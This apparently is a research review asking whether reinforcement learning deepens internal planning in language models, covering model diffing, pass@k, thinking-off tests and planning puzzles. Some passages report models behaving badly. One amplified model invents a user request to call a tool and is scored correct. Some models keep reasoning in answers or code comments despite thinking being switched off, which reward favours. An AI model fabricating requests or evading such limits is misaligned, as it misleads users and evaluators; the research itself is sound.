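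Imitation training added many features that were almost exclusive to the trained model and removed some of the model's original features. Reinforcement learning added and removed few features. Most features in the reinforcement-trained models were shared with the base model, which fits the idea that reinforcement learning changes how a model uses what it already has.

Shi and colleagues then looked for features that help models on subjects outside mathematics. They took questions that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement-trained model got right, and picked out features that were consistently more active in the trained model. Across five sets of questions on science and common sense, they found 50 such features in the 4B model and 16 in the 7B model. Switching these off made the trained models fail 14–46% of the questions they had answered correctly. Amplifying them in the base models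 fixed 13–56% of the errors.

The design exaggerates these effects. The base model had failed every question in the test, so any disturbance could only improve its score. If it switched to another option at random, it would be right about a third of the time on questions with four options. Several of the reported improvements are no larger than that. The 4B base model also scored only 20.1% on CommonsenseQA, about what random guessing gives with five options, so part of its gain may have been the ability to answer in the expected format.

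This experiment provides no evidence that the 50 or 16 features relate to later steps. Shi and colleagues chose the features for their association with correct answers, not for what they represent, and measured them at the final token position. Some of the features could represent a planned step, but they could also represent something else, such as careful reading.

### Two readings of a small change

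The simplest reading of these studies is that the base model already has the kinds of reasoning it needs, and reinforcement learning changes when it uses them. The base model shares most of its features with the trained model and writes most of the same tokens. If this reading is right, the planning horizon may not have grown at all.

Small changes at each step compound, and they can decide whether a model can solve a problem in practice. If a solution depends on 20 decisions, a base model that gets each one right half the time will succeed about once in a million attempts, while a trained model that gets each one right 95% of the time will succeed in about 36% of attempts. A study of single decisions would find that the base model had every ability it needed, even though it would almost never solve the whole problem.

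*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in tasks with many turns. A base model gave a trained agent's individual actions only slightly lower probabilities than its own. These small differences added up quickly. By the end of a successful run, the trained agent gave everything it had written a probability roughly 10^99 times higher than the base model did (a difference of about 228 in natural log probability). This figure does not measure the base model's ability, because the base model could still have solved some of the tasks with different wording.

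Both of these examples concern reliability, and neither requires the trained model to look further ahead. A comparison would support deeper planning only if it showed that the trained model's early decisions depend on a representation of later ones. None of these studies set out to find such a dependence. Troitskii and colleagues started from the word "wait", Shi and colleagues from correct answers, and Venhoff and colleagues from kinds of sentence.

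Crosscoders and adapters may also miss deeper planning because they describe changes as a limited number of separate features. If training slightly adjusted thousands of existing features so that together they represented a plan, no single feature would stand out as new. Venhoff and colleagues designed their hybrid partly because a rule for when to check and when to backtrack coordinates many steps, which makes it hard to break down into individual features. But their method has no vector for the content of a plan. The lack of planning features in these studies is therefore weak evidence against deeper planning, although it leaves the claim without support from the models' internals.

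### What a base model can solve in many tries

Another way to test selection is to give the base model many attempts. If training only makes a model more reliable, the base model should eventually solve the same problems. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. They usually make a larger number of attempts, n, and count the successes, c:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

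Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. Unreliable models can still score high on this measure. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has a pass@256 of about 92%.

In 2025, Yue and colleagues used pass@k to argue that reinforcement learning mainly helps models find solutions that were already within the base model's reach. As k grew, the base models caught up. Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued the opposite in *ProRL*, that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. The dispute has continued, and Zhang and colleagues' results for Qwen3-4B on AIME give some support to Yue's side:

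| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model | Base model with swapped tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The trained model's lead lasted through many attempts but was gone by 256, partly because its attempts resemble each other. Among 16 responses to a problem, it produced about 3 different openings, while the base model produced nearly 16. The mixture of the two models kept more of this variety than the trained model and solved more problems. The mixture's lead over the base model is less certain, because the confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to 10.7 points.

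AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so some successes in 256 varied attempts may come from lucky guesses or faulty reasoning, which would make the base model look more capable than it is. The mixture's result also shows that the trained model's pass@256 understates the value of its choices, which helped more when combined with the base model's variety.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, extended the test to models that can search for information. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, with GRPO on 200 questions, allowing up to five rounds of interaction. They then compared it with the starting model on 100 questions in which the result of one search determined what to search for next. With 64 attempts at each question, the trained model solved 81 and the starting model solved 77.

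Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what an agent can do on tasks of this kind, but the evidence is weak. The trained model gained five questions and lost one, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 22% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. It also gained five and lost one on simpler questions where the two searches were independent, so there is little sign that the benefit was specific to chained searches. Their analysis attributes the improvement mostly to how the agent uses the information it finds, not to what it searches for, which is not what one would expect if the agent had learned to plan its searches further ahead.

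Zhu and colleagues also found, on four interactive benchmarks, that trained agents stayed ahead of base models as the number of attempts grew. Neither result refutes Yue and colleagues' findings on single-response mathematics. Pass@k has a further problem on long tasks, because a base model may have all the necessary abilities and still fail every attempt that researchers can run.

### Models trained to act

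Model diffing would be most relevant here if applied to long-horizon training, but the closest published example involves much shorter tasks. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) compares the base model Qwen2.5-3B with a version that learned to call tools through reinforcement learning, using crosscoders that reserve some features for each model. The paper describes features reserved for the trained model that respond to instructions about tools, tool-call syntax, earlier turns in the conversation and similar context, but none that concern a later action.

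In a test with 40 prompts, amplifying one of these features made the trained model name a suitable tool 65 percentage points more often. But the feature seems to control whether the model makes a call at all, largely regardless of whether it needs one. In the published example, the model without amplification replied that the request was unclear and asked for details. With the feature amplified, it made up a user request to split a list into chunks and called a tool to do it, which the scoring counted as correct.

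No published study appears to have compared a model's internals before and after training on long agent tasks, though AI companies may have done so privately. Zhu and colleagues compared behavior instead, putting a 4-billion-parameter model in identical situations before and after multi-turn reinforcement learning and scoring its next actions. In FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes, they could calculate the exact value of every move, assuming perfect play afterwards. In a programming task, they scored each version of the code by the tests it passed.

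The trained model chose a better action than the base model in only 42.8% of situations in the game and 46.8% in the programming task. When the researchers inserted a mistake just before the decision, it chose better in about two thirds of cases on both tasks. It was also no better than the base model early in a run and gained its advantage only later. Deeper planning should have improved its early moves in the game, so recovery from errors explains the result better. However, the scores are biased because they measure moves against perfect play, so a cautious move may score badly even if it suits an agent that makes mistakes.

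Liu and Qian (2026), in *Reach or Solve?*, compared a reinforcement-trained agent with one trained on demonstrations in text-based household tasks. They had one agent take over from another to separate progress towards a goal from the final steps. In unfamiliar rooms, the reinforcement-trained agent got within two actions of success in 82.5% of runs, compared with 13.3% for the demonstration-trained agent. When both continued from exact copies of those situations, the reinforcement-trained agent finished 95.7% of the tasks and the other finished 56.5%.

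Getting close to the goal that much more often could be a sign of better planning, or only of having learned not to get stuck. When the other agent failed to get close, it was almost always repeating actions that changed nothing, so learning to avoid this would be enough to produce much the same advantage. Without access to the agent's hidden states, Liu and Qian could not determine whether it had also learned to plan.

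## Testing reasoning models with their thinking switched off or cut short

Even without access to hidden states, researchers can test for internal planning by taking away a model's visible reasoning and measuring how well it does without it. If training has deepened internal planning, part of the improvement should survive:

surviving share = gain from training with thinking off / gain from training with thinking on

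Suppose training raises a model's accuracy from 40% to 70% with thinking on, and from 20% to 26% with thinking off. The surviving share of the gain is then 6/30, or 20%.

A high share could also come from steadier execution. A model with a low share could still be planning internally, since it might choose its method that way but need to write out the arithmetic. A practical problem is that a model can keep reasoning in writing after its thinking is switched off.

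### Four ways to remove the reasoning

Hybrid reasoning models, such as Qwen3, use the same weights in two modes. With thinking on, the model writes its reasoning in a marked block and then answers. With thinking off, the software puts an empty block in the prompt, and the model begins its answer immediately. For models without this switch, researchers can insert the empty block themselves, force an immediate answer, or interrupt the reasoning.

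| Method | What researchers do | What the model can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Mode switch | Turn thinking off in a model trained to work both ways | An answer of any length, including worked steps |
| Empty thinking block | Insert a finished block in a model trained always to think | An answer of any length, in an unfamiliar format |
| Forced immediate answer | Make the model begin with the answer itself | Its computation on the prompt, including any extra text there |
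| Truncation | Stop the reasoning at a set point and demand an answer | Everything it has written so far |

Forcing an immediate answer is the only method that removes written reasoning altogether. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, reports that after an empty thinking block, some responses go directly to the answer. In others, the model starts thinking again and may or may not write a second marker to close the block.

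### Reasoning that reappears in the answer

*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen3-8B, with its thinking switched off, to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has no thinking mode. Qwen3's answers on AIME 2024 averaged 4,062 tokens, versus 1,729 for Qwen2.5. Across MATH500, Qwen3 used words such as "wait" and "hmm" 646 times, and Qwen2.5 never used them.

Wang and colleagues also had a language model judge the answers of three Qwen3 models with thinking off, and it found reasoning in 92–100% of the answers. This probably exaggerates the problem, because the judge counted any step-by-step working, which ordinary instruction-tuned models also write. They don't report the judge's results for Qwen2.5, which would have allowed a comparison.

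Their training experiment shows how badly a thinking-off test can mislead. They trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model only on direct answers, and it scored 53.1% on MATH500 with answers of about 430 tokens. They trained another copy on a mixture of direct answers and long reasoning, and it scored 77.4% with its thinking off. But its answers averaged 2,971 tokens and were full of "wait", so the 24-point gain is not a reliable measure of what the network can do without reasoning. On AIME 2024, where its answers were about 850 tokens long, it scored 5%, compared with 2.3% for the copy trained only on direct answers.

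Agents can also reason in their tool calls. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, Claude Opus 4.5 lost little accuracy when its thinking was off, because it used its Python tool as a notepad. It repeatedly wrote long comments in code that printed something simple.

*Path-Lock Expert* (2026) tries to stop reasoning from leaking into answers when thinking is off by giving each mode its own feed-forward layers. With thinking off, the resulting model reasons much less in its answers and is also more accurate, so accuracy in this mode does not have to come from leaked reasoning. However, much of it seems to come from leaked reasoning in models that share all their weights between modes.

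### Where a gain with thinking off comes from

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) analyzed such a gain in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with thinking always off and the reward based only on the final answer. They then tested the models on 90 AIME problems, again with thinking off.

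The largest model's accuracy rose from 17% to 43%, but its average answer also grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens. Words and phrases expressing reflection, such as "wait" or "let me check", rose from about 1 to 13 per answer. The higher accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that the network had learned to work out more internally. The original model scored 74% with thinking on, so it already had abilities that could account for the improvement. Zhu and colleagues call the use of these abilities with thinking off "thinking leakage". They intervened on the 8-billion-parameter model's weights, activations and attention heads to find out how much of the gain this leakage explains.

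They started with the weights. Training had changed the original weights W₀ by some amount ΔW, and they exaggerated the change without any further training:

new weights = W₀ + c × ΔW

| Model (8 billion parameters) | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Responses that close a thinking block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, thinking off | 17% | 2,700 | 0% |
| Trained, c = 1 | 43% | 7,700 | 0% |
| c = 2 | 69% | 14,200 | 19% |
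| c = 3 | 72% | 19,200 | 51% |
| c = 5 | 42% | 28,400 | 41% |

With a larger c, the model began to write the marker that closes a thinking block, although no block was open and the reward did not depend on it. The original model never wrote this marker in 1,260 responses with thinking off. In the trained model's responses, the marker appeared about 91% of the way through, almost exactly where it appears with thinking on. This is strong evidence that training had pushed the model towards its existing thinking mode.

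No value of c raised accuracy above the 74% that the original model reached with thinking on. Zhu and colleagues take this as a further sign that training had added nothing new. It is a weaker sign than the earlier ones, because large values of c distort the model, and even at c = 3 about 18% of responses hit the 32,768-token limit before finishing.

### Exchanging part of the hidden state

Changing the weights shows where training was heading, but not what the trained model's accuracy depends on. To find that out, the researchers gave the original model the same text under both prompts, with thinking on and with thinking off, and recorded how its hidden states differed. At each layer, eight directions captured most of the difference. They then let one model write an answer while the other read the same tokens, and replaced only the part of the hidden state that lay in those eight directions:

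new state = state + P × (other model's state − state)

Here P keeps the part that lies in the eight directions and discards the rest. The researchers did this at every token and in every layer except the last.

They collected 180 responses under each condition. The original model got 34 right and the trained model 74, a gain of 40. When the trained model received the original's values in the eight directions, it got only 44 right, losing 30 of the 40 extra correct answers, and its responses shrank from 7,000 to 4,200 tokens. When the original model received the trained model's values, it improved from 34 to 54, half of the gain. Swapping the eight directions along which the hidden states vary most removed only 9 of the 40 extra correct answers, and swapping random directions removed none.

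These counts are small, so the 95% interval for the 30 lost answers is wide, roughly 13 to 47 if the responses are treated as independent. Leakage could therefore explain anywhere from less than half of the gain to all of it.

The result is also compatible with some internal planning. If the model plans further ahead internally when its thinking is on, the eight directions could carry part of that planning, and exchanging them would remove it along with the extra text. Zhu and colleagues did not hold answer length constant, so they could not separate the two effects.

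### How training undoes the off switch

The two prompts differ only in the four tokens of the empty block, and information from those tokens reaches the answer only through attention. About 90% of the model's attention heads give the block almost no attention. When the researchers blocked attention to it in the 5% of heads that attend to it most, the original 8-billion-parameter model's hidden states moved 78% of the way towards thinking mode. Doing the same in an equal number of random heads moved them 3% of the way.

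Training works through some of the same heads. Copying one head's output from the trained model into the original reproduced 44% of the shift that training caused. Training therefore seems to have weakened the effect of the empty block. But the researchers measured this in hidden states on fixed text, so it doesn't show how much of the accuracy depends on these heads.

The reward did not depend on style, but it still favoured leakage. Zhu and colleagues used the original model to score how closely each response resembled that model's thinking. Among attempts at the same question, the correct ones scored about 3 percentile points higher. GRPO reinforces correct attempts, so this small difference can add up over many steps. One training step on these responses moved the model towards thinking mode, while the same step with the advantages shuffled moved it slightly away.

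If this holds more widely, models are under less pressure to plan internally, because they can easily earn more reward by writing more, even when their developers have tried to prevent it.

The study covers only part of what a thinking-off test is meant to show, because its models were trained with thinking off and the test is usually intended for models trained with thinking on. Each task also required only a single mathematics answer, with no tools and no later turns to plan for.

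### A second estimate

Liu and Honavar (*Thinking Leakage*, 2026) audited more training methods: GRPO, imitation of worked solutions, and a form of self-distillation. They trained two Qwen3 models and MiniCPM4.1-8B with thinking off, then tested them on 120 competition problems. They represented thinking as a single direction, calculated by subtracting the model's average hidden state with thinking off from its average with thinking on.

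Adding this direction to the untrained models' hidden states reproduced 92–110% of the best gain from training. This shows that thinking behaviour is enough to produce such a gain, but not that it produced the gain in the trained models. To test whether it did, Liu and Honavar subtracted the amount each trained model had moved along the direction. This removed 42–79% of the gain, and 54.5% on average.

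Subtracting something from a model's hidden states might lower accuracy by damaging the model, and the intervention did make the models repeat themselves more. But two models had moved away from thinking and lost accuracy during training, and damage would not explain why undoing that shift made them more accurate.

The range of 42–79% comes from nine of fifteen trained models, chosen because they had both improved and moved towards thinking, so it may overstate leakage in general. The rest of the gain is not necessarily new ability, because a single direction can miss much of the leakage. When Zhu and colleagues exchanged one direction instead of eight, they removed only 22% of their gain. The two teams calculated their directions differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

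In both studies, training seems to do more than make a model reflect more often. When Zhu and colleagues steered the original model to use about as many reflection words as the trained one, it solved 29% of the problems, compared with 43% for the trained model. Liu and Honavar found that, for each point of accuracy gained, steering produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as many reflection words as training did. Training may teach a model to reflect at more useful moments, which would fit Venhoff and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning mainly changes when a model uses its kinds of reasoning. Better timing would still be an improvement in visible reasoning.

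### Opposite results from the same model

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a case where testing in the two modes led to opposite conclusions. Verma trained all the weights of Qwen3-14B by reinforcement learning on mathematics and tested the model on AIME 2024. In plain decoding, the model answered without its thinking mode and always wrote its most probable token.

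| AIME 2024 accuracy | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain decoding | 0.100 | 0.267 |
| Thinking on | 0.458 | 0.222 |

Verma first recorded the gain in plain decoding, five more problems out of 30, as a success, but now attributes it mostly to how the scoring script extracted answers. The loss with thinking on is better established because it is much larger than the variation between repeated runs. The loss doesn't seem to be a general effect of reinforcement learning. A 14-billion-parameter model trained with a lighter method that freezes the original weights and trains a small added part scored 0.467 with thinking on, about the same as before training.

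The surviving share is meaningless here, because the gain with thinking on is negative. The gap between the two modes is a simpler measure, but it would also mislead. Before training, thinking raised the score by about 36 points; afterwards it made almost no difference. The gap closed mostly because the model became worse at using its visible reasoning, but someone who saw only the trained model might conclude that it had learned to do internally what it used to do in writing.

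### Empty blocks and early cut-offs

In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025), Ma, He and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model that always thinks before it answers. They began each response with a thinking block that contained only "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." They compared the results with those of the same model thinking normally and those of Qwen-32B-Instruct, which has the same architecture but was not trained on long reasoning.

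On two sets of formal proofs, the model did as well with an empty thinking block as with normal thinking, while using less than a third of the tokens. It clearly outperformed Qwen-32B-Instruct in both conditions. With the empty block, it also beat Qwen-32B-Instruct on AIME and a set of programming problems, although its first attempts on these were less accurate than with normal thinking. Part of the benefit of reasoning training therefore remained when the thinking block was empty.

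We would expect this result if training had deepened internal planning, but other explanations are at least as good. The model still wrote out a full solution after the empty block. On the programming problems, the block hardly reduced the number of tokens, which suggests that the reasoning moved into the solution. The model was also distilled rather than trained by reinforcement learning.

The results of these tests also depend on how hard the problems are. *AdaptThink* (2025) forced a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 to close its thinking block with its first token, and found that thinking helped notably only on hard problems. A test on easy problems will therefore show little loss from switching thinking off, regardless of how training has changed the network.

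Ma and colleagues also capped total tokens. If the model reached the limit while still thinking, the software closed the block and prompted it for a final answer. With 700 tokens on AMC 2023, another mathematics competition, the model scored 51.3% with the empty block and 28.9% with normal thinking. At 700 tokens, a model that thinks at length has barely started, while one with an empty block may have finished its solution, so the gap doesn't show that thinking does harm. At around 3,500 tokens, normal thinking gave more accurate first attempts.

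Cutting responses short can also make a good model score badly. Verma describes an evaluation that stopped responses at 512 tokens, often before the model had reached its answer. With thinking off and a limit of 2,048 tokens, the trained model scored 90.5% and its base 89.5%. Under a tight limit, training that lengthens reasoning will seem to do harm and training that shortens it will seem to help, even if neither changes what the network can do internally.

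Interrupting the same reasoning at several points is more informative because it shows when the answer settles. *SPORK* did this with tool calls. Even then, the model can use everything it wrote before the interruption. If the answer is right at an early cut, the model didn't need the later text for that answer, but it may have needed the earlier text.

### Answers with no working at all

Forcing a model to answer immediately avoids leakage, since the model has no room to write anything else. Ryan Greenblatt ran tests of this kind in December 2025 on 907 mostly easy competition problems. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 45% of them correctly without writing out any steps.

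This rose to 51% when the prompt also contained filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 300. Meaningless Latin text and repeating the problem worked equally well. Filler adds no information, but it gives the network more token positions at which to compute before it answers. The number of layers still limits the longest chain of dependent steps, so the extra computation has to run in parallel. A model can therefore do useful work on a problem while reading irrelevant text. This ability probably doesn't depend on long reasoning training, because Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024 without a thinking mode, already benefited from repeated problems.

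In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (2025), Greenblatt converted such scores into a time horizon, which is how long humans take on problems that a model solves half the time, here with no written working. Opus 4.5's horizon was 3.5 minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every nine months across successive models. If that rate has continued, it would be eight or nine minutes by the end of 2026.

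Opus 4.5 itself estimated the human times, which are how long a typical AIME participant would need. Greenblatt considers the estimates roughly reasonable but would prefer measurements of real people. Comparing different generations of models is a bigger limitation for judging the effect of training, because they differ in size and pretraining data as well as in reinforcement learning, and any of these could explain the trend.

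Greenblatt's test of chained facts shows less steady progress. One question in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* is which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. The model has to recall the age (86) and then the element (radon) without writing the age down. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of such two-step questions correctly and Claude Opus 4 answered 31%, but the newer Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4. This drop would be surprising if each round of training deepened internal reasoning in general, though the two models may also differ in which facts they recall easily.

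Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 60%, but its reasoning can't be switched off. To work around this, Greenblatt wrote the start of its answers and marked a response wrong if it came back with any reasoning. He notes a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without the service reporting it. Developers who hide a model's reasoning or make it compulsory make this test harder for outsiders to run.

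These experiments measure hidden calculation, which is related to internal planning but distinct from it. In the Tesla question, 86 is an intermediate result that the model never writes. In planning, an intended later output shapes the steps leading to it. An immediate answer has almost no such steps, so the method that best prevents leakage is poorly suited to detecting plans.

### A fairer test

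In a better test, the model would choose, without written reasoning, a short first action whose value depends on later ones, such as the opening move of a puzzle or the first file to open in a repository. Researchers could check whether that action suited the rest of the task. This is easier with planning puzzles, which researchers have also run with thinking on and off, because researchers can calculate the best move.

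The comparison needs two copies of the same starting model that differ only in the training under study, both run in the same mode with the same prompt. Verma also recommends using the same evaluation script, since a difference in scores may otherwise come only from how the script extracts answers. Researchers should report results with thinking on and off side by side, which would reveal a case like Verma's, where results in the two modes move in opposite directions.

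Researchers should cap the answer at a length that leaves room for the action but not for working it out, perhaps ten tokens for a move. They should first show both copies a few examples of the format, because a model trained to reason at length may otherwise fail by starting an explanation. They should also remove any tools that can serve as notepads. If the task needs longer answers, they can compare answer lengths, count reflection words and use the original model to score how closely the answers resemble its thinking, as Zhu and colleagues did. If a gain shrinks as the cap is tightened, it probably came from written reasoning.

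The tasks should range from one step to many. If the trained copy improves by the same amount on all of them, it may only have learned to make better single choices. If it plans more deeply, its advantage should grow with the number of steps it must look ahead to choose a good first action. The test also needs far more problems than AIME provides. At an accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points with 30 problems and about 4 with 500.

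## Testing planning on classical puzzles

Puzzles are useful for testing planning because a program can check every move and often calculate the best solution. In a classical planning task, the model gets a starting state, a goal and a list of possible actions, each with its effects and the conditions that must hold before it. The model must produce a plan, which is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. Researchers usually write these tasks in PDDL, a formal planning language, so that a checker such as VAL can simulate a proposed plan step by step. The checker rejects the plan if the conditions for any action don't hold or if the plan doesn't reach the goal.

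### A problem with three blocks

The best-known task is Blocksworld, which *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) calls a canonical stress test for planning in language models. A robot hand rearranges blocks on a table. It can hold only one block at a time, and it can't take a block that has another on top. It has four actions: pick up a block from the table, put one down on the table, stack one on another, and unstack one from another.

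Suppose block C sits on block A, with B beside them on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The shortest plan has six actions:

1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put C down.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

The choice that needs foresight comes at step 3. With C on the table, the robot could pick up A and stack it on B, which would immediately achieve half the goal. But it would then have to take A off again to move B, bringing the whole plan to ten actions. A model can avoid this mistake by looking ahead, or by always building towers from the bottom up, a rule that requires no look-ahead.

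The puzzle may also be in the model's training data. To reduce the advantage this gives, researchers change the words but keep the problem the same. *AlgoPilot* (2026) describes Mystery Blocksworld, in which actions have names such as "attack", "succumb" and "overcome", so the model has to infer what they do from their conditions and effects. Other versions use random strings, because a fixed set of substitute words could end up in training data too. A conventional planning program doesn't use the meanings of names, so it does equally well on every version.

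### Scores from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, standard language models did badly even on small problems. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested them on PlanBench, a benchmark that includes 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. The best model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of these. No model reached 5% on the Mystery version, which disguises the vocabulary of the problems. The disguise was only part of the difficulty, because GPT-4 solved just 10% even when the prompt explained how to translate the words back.

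OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning-trained model, solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of the disguised ones and 37.3% of those that used random strings. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) also reported that the model did much worse on longer problems, solving 23.63% of 110 undisguised problems that needed at least 20 steps.

A constant error rate per step can't explain that drop. The easier problems needed between 2 and 16 steps. Even if all of them had needed only two, a success rate of 97.8% would mean about 98.9% per step, and o1-preview should then have solved about 64% of problems that needed 40 steps. So each step must have been harder to get right in the longer problems. The model may not have looked far enough ahead, but it also had to keep track of up to 20 blocks. It may also have run out of reasoning tokens, since Valmeekam and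 colleagues noticed that its use of them levelled off and suspected a cap.

They also gave o1-preview 100 problems with impossible goals. It recognised 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. An answer that looks like a complete plan therefore doesn't guarantee that the model had found a route to the goal.

By 2026 the results had changed. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, including Blocksworld, Sokoban and several kinds of delivery problem. The tasks are far harder than those in PlanBench, with up to 477 blocks. The models received the PDDL description, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes, but no tools. For the disguised version, the researchers replaced every name with a random string. They later extended the study to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

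| Model or planner | Standard tasks solved | Disguised tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

In its reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly identified four of the eight disguised domains from their structure alone, including Blocksworld and Sokoban. But recognising a domain doesn't seem to account for its high score. With the names disguised, it solved seven fewer tasks both in the four domains it recognised (97, down from 104) and in the other four (134, down from 141).

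These results are strong evidence that language models can produce long valid plans. There appear to be no comparable results for later frontier models such as GPT-5.5, so the scores probably understate what current models can do.

### Long plans that need little foresight

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however long. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often used the well-known strategy of moving every block to the table and then building the goal from scratch. This takes at most four actions per block, two to put it on the table and two to place it in its tower. With 300 blocks, the plan can exceed a thousand actions, but choosing the next action is no harder than with ten blocks.

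The models were strongest in domains with repetitive patterns of action. In Spanner, where a worker collects tools and tightens nuts, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved all 45 tasks, while the best classical planner solved 38. They were weaker in Sokoban, where one bad push can make a puzzle unsolvable, so foresight matters more. Each model solved 15 of 45 tasks there, compared with 22 for Scorpion Maidu. The two domains differ in many ways, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that much of the models' success comes from applying a good procedure.

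Asking for the shortest plan makes it harder to succeed with a crude strategy. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld problems where the blocks it needed were buried in different towers. They could calculate the length of the shortest plan directly:

shortest plan = 2 × (blocks on top of the needed ones) + 2 × (needed blocks − 1)

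In one problem, the goal was to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks lay on top of block 3 and three on top of block 16, so the shortest plan had 2 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 22 actions.

Bohnet and colleagues report that the model's successful plans closely followed this optimum, even on problems that needed more than 100 blocks. This is hard to reconcile with their other figures. On the same problems, the model found a valid plan about 58% of the time but a shortest plan only 21% of the time, so most of its valid plans were longer than necessary.

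Even finding a shortest plan requires little look-ahead in these problems, because the model can simply uncover each needed block and then stack them in order. The researchers also tried a version with two needed blocks in each tower, where this method no longer gives the shortest plan. The model still solved about 58% of the problems, but it found a shortest plan for only 10%, and its valid plans were typically 25–35% too long. They conclude that it had learned an efficient strategy for the simpler case and fell back on a less efficient one when the blocks interfered with each other. If it had been comparing whole plans, in text or internally, its plans should have been closer to the shortest length.

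### How much reasoning text a plan takes

Gemini 3 Pro used about 47 reasoning tokens per step of the shortest plan across all the problem types that Bohnet and colleagues tried. At that rate, the 22-step problem would take about 1,000 tokens. The model's own summary of its reasoning on that problem lists the seven blocks above block 3, then the three above block 16, and then the draft actions one by one.

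Bohnet and colleagues considered two explanations. The model may simulate the puzzle in its reasoning text, using the text as working memory. Or its hidden states may contain a kind of map, in which blocks from the same tower lie close together, so that the model can find the right tower without searching the whole description. They think the evidence strongly favours simulation in text, though a map might also help. They couldn't test for a map because they had no access to the model's activations.

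The linear growth is weaker evidence than it seems. If the model had worked out the plan internally and then drafted and double-checked it in writing, its written reasoning would also grow by a constant amount per step. The model writes a lot about each step, but we can't tell from the token count when it chose the step.

*A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) investigates whether a linear probe can read facts about the state of a puzzle from a model's hidden states, such as, in Blocksworld, that nothing is on top of a certain block. Finding these facts would not show that the model plans. A planner needs to know where the blocks are, but a model could represent their positions perfectly and still choose each move without looking ahead.

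### The same puzzles with thinking on and off

If models plan mostly in their reasoning text, they should do much worse with thinking switched off. The puzzles in *LEXICON* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) suit this test because they forbid the obvious solution. In one, an agent can reach a red ball in 4 actions by going through a green door. The researchers then required the door to stay locked and added two other conditions, including one about moving a box. With these constraints, the shortest plan took 14 actions.

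They measured how often Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced a valid plan with thinking off and only one such condition:

| Environment | Valid plans |
|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 0% |
| Sokoban | 0% |
| Logistics (deliveries by truck and plane) | 5% |
| AlfWorld (household tasks) | 12% |
| BabyAI (rooms, doors and objects) | 20% |

It never found a shortest plan when there was more than one condition. Reasoning models often found one when there were few conditions, but they too failed as the number grew. OpenAI's o3 found a shortest plan for 76% of Blocksworld problems with one condition, 30% with three, and none with ten.

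Some of DeepSeek-R1's planning is easy to see in its written reasoning, where Mantenoglou and colleagues found it setting subgoals, comparing possible continuations several moves ahead, and revising earlier choices. It looked for a plan that worked and then tried to shorten it, rather than searching systematically for the shortest one.

The poor results without thinking don't show that the network has no internal plans. A plan counts as valid only if every action is legal, so a model that planned three moves ahead internally would still score zero if it lost track of the state by the tenth move. The scores could also be too high, because switching thinking off doesn't reliably stop a model from reasoning in its answer.

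*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length before answering. It tested them on four puzzles of adjustable size: Blocksworld, a puzzle in which checkers swap sides, a river crossing, and the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. On small puzzles, the models without thinking did as well or better for the same number of tokens. Thinking helped on medium-sized puzzles, but every model failed on large ones.

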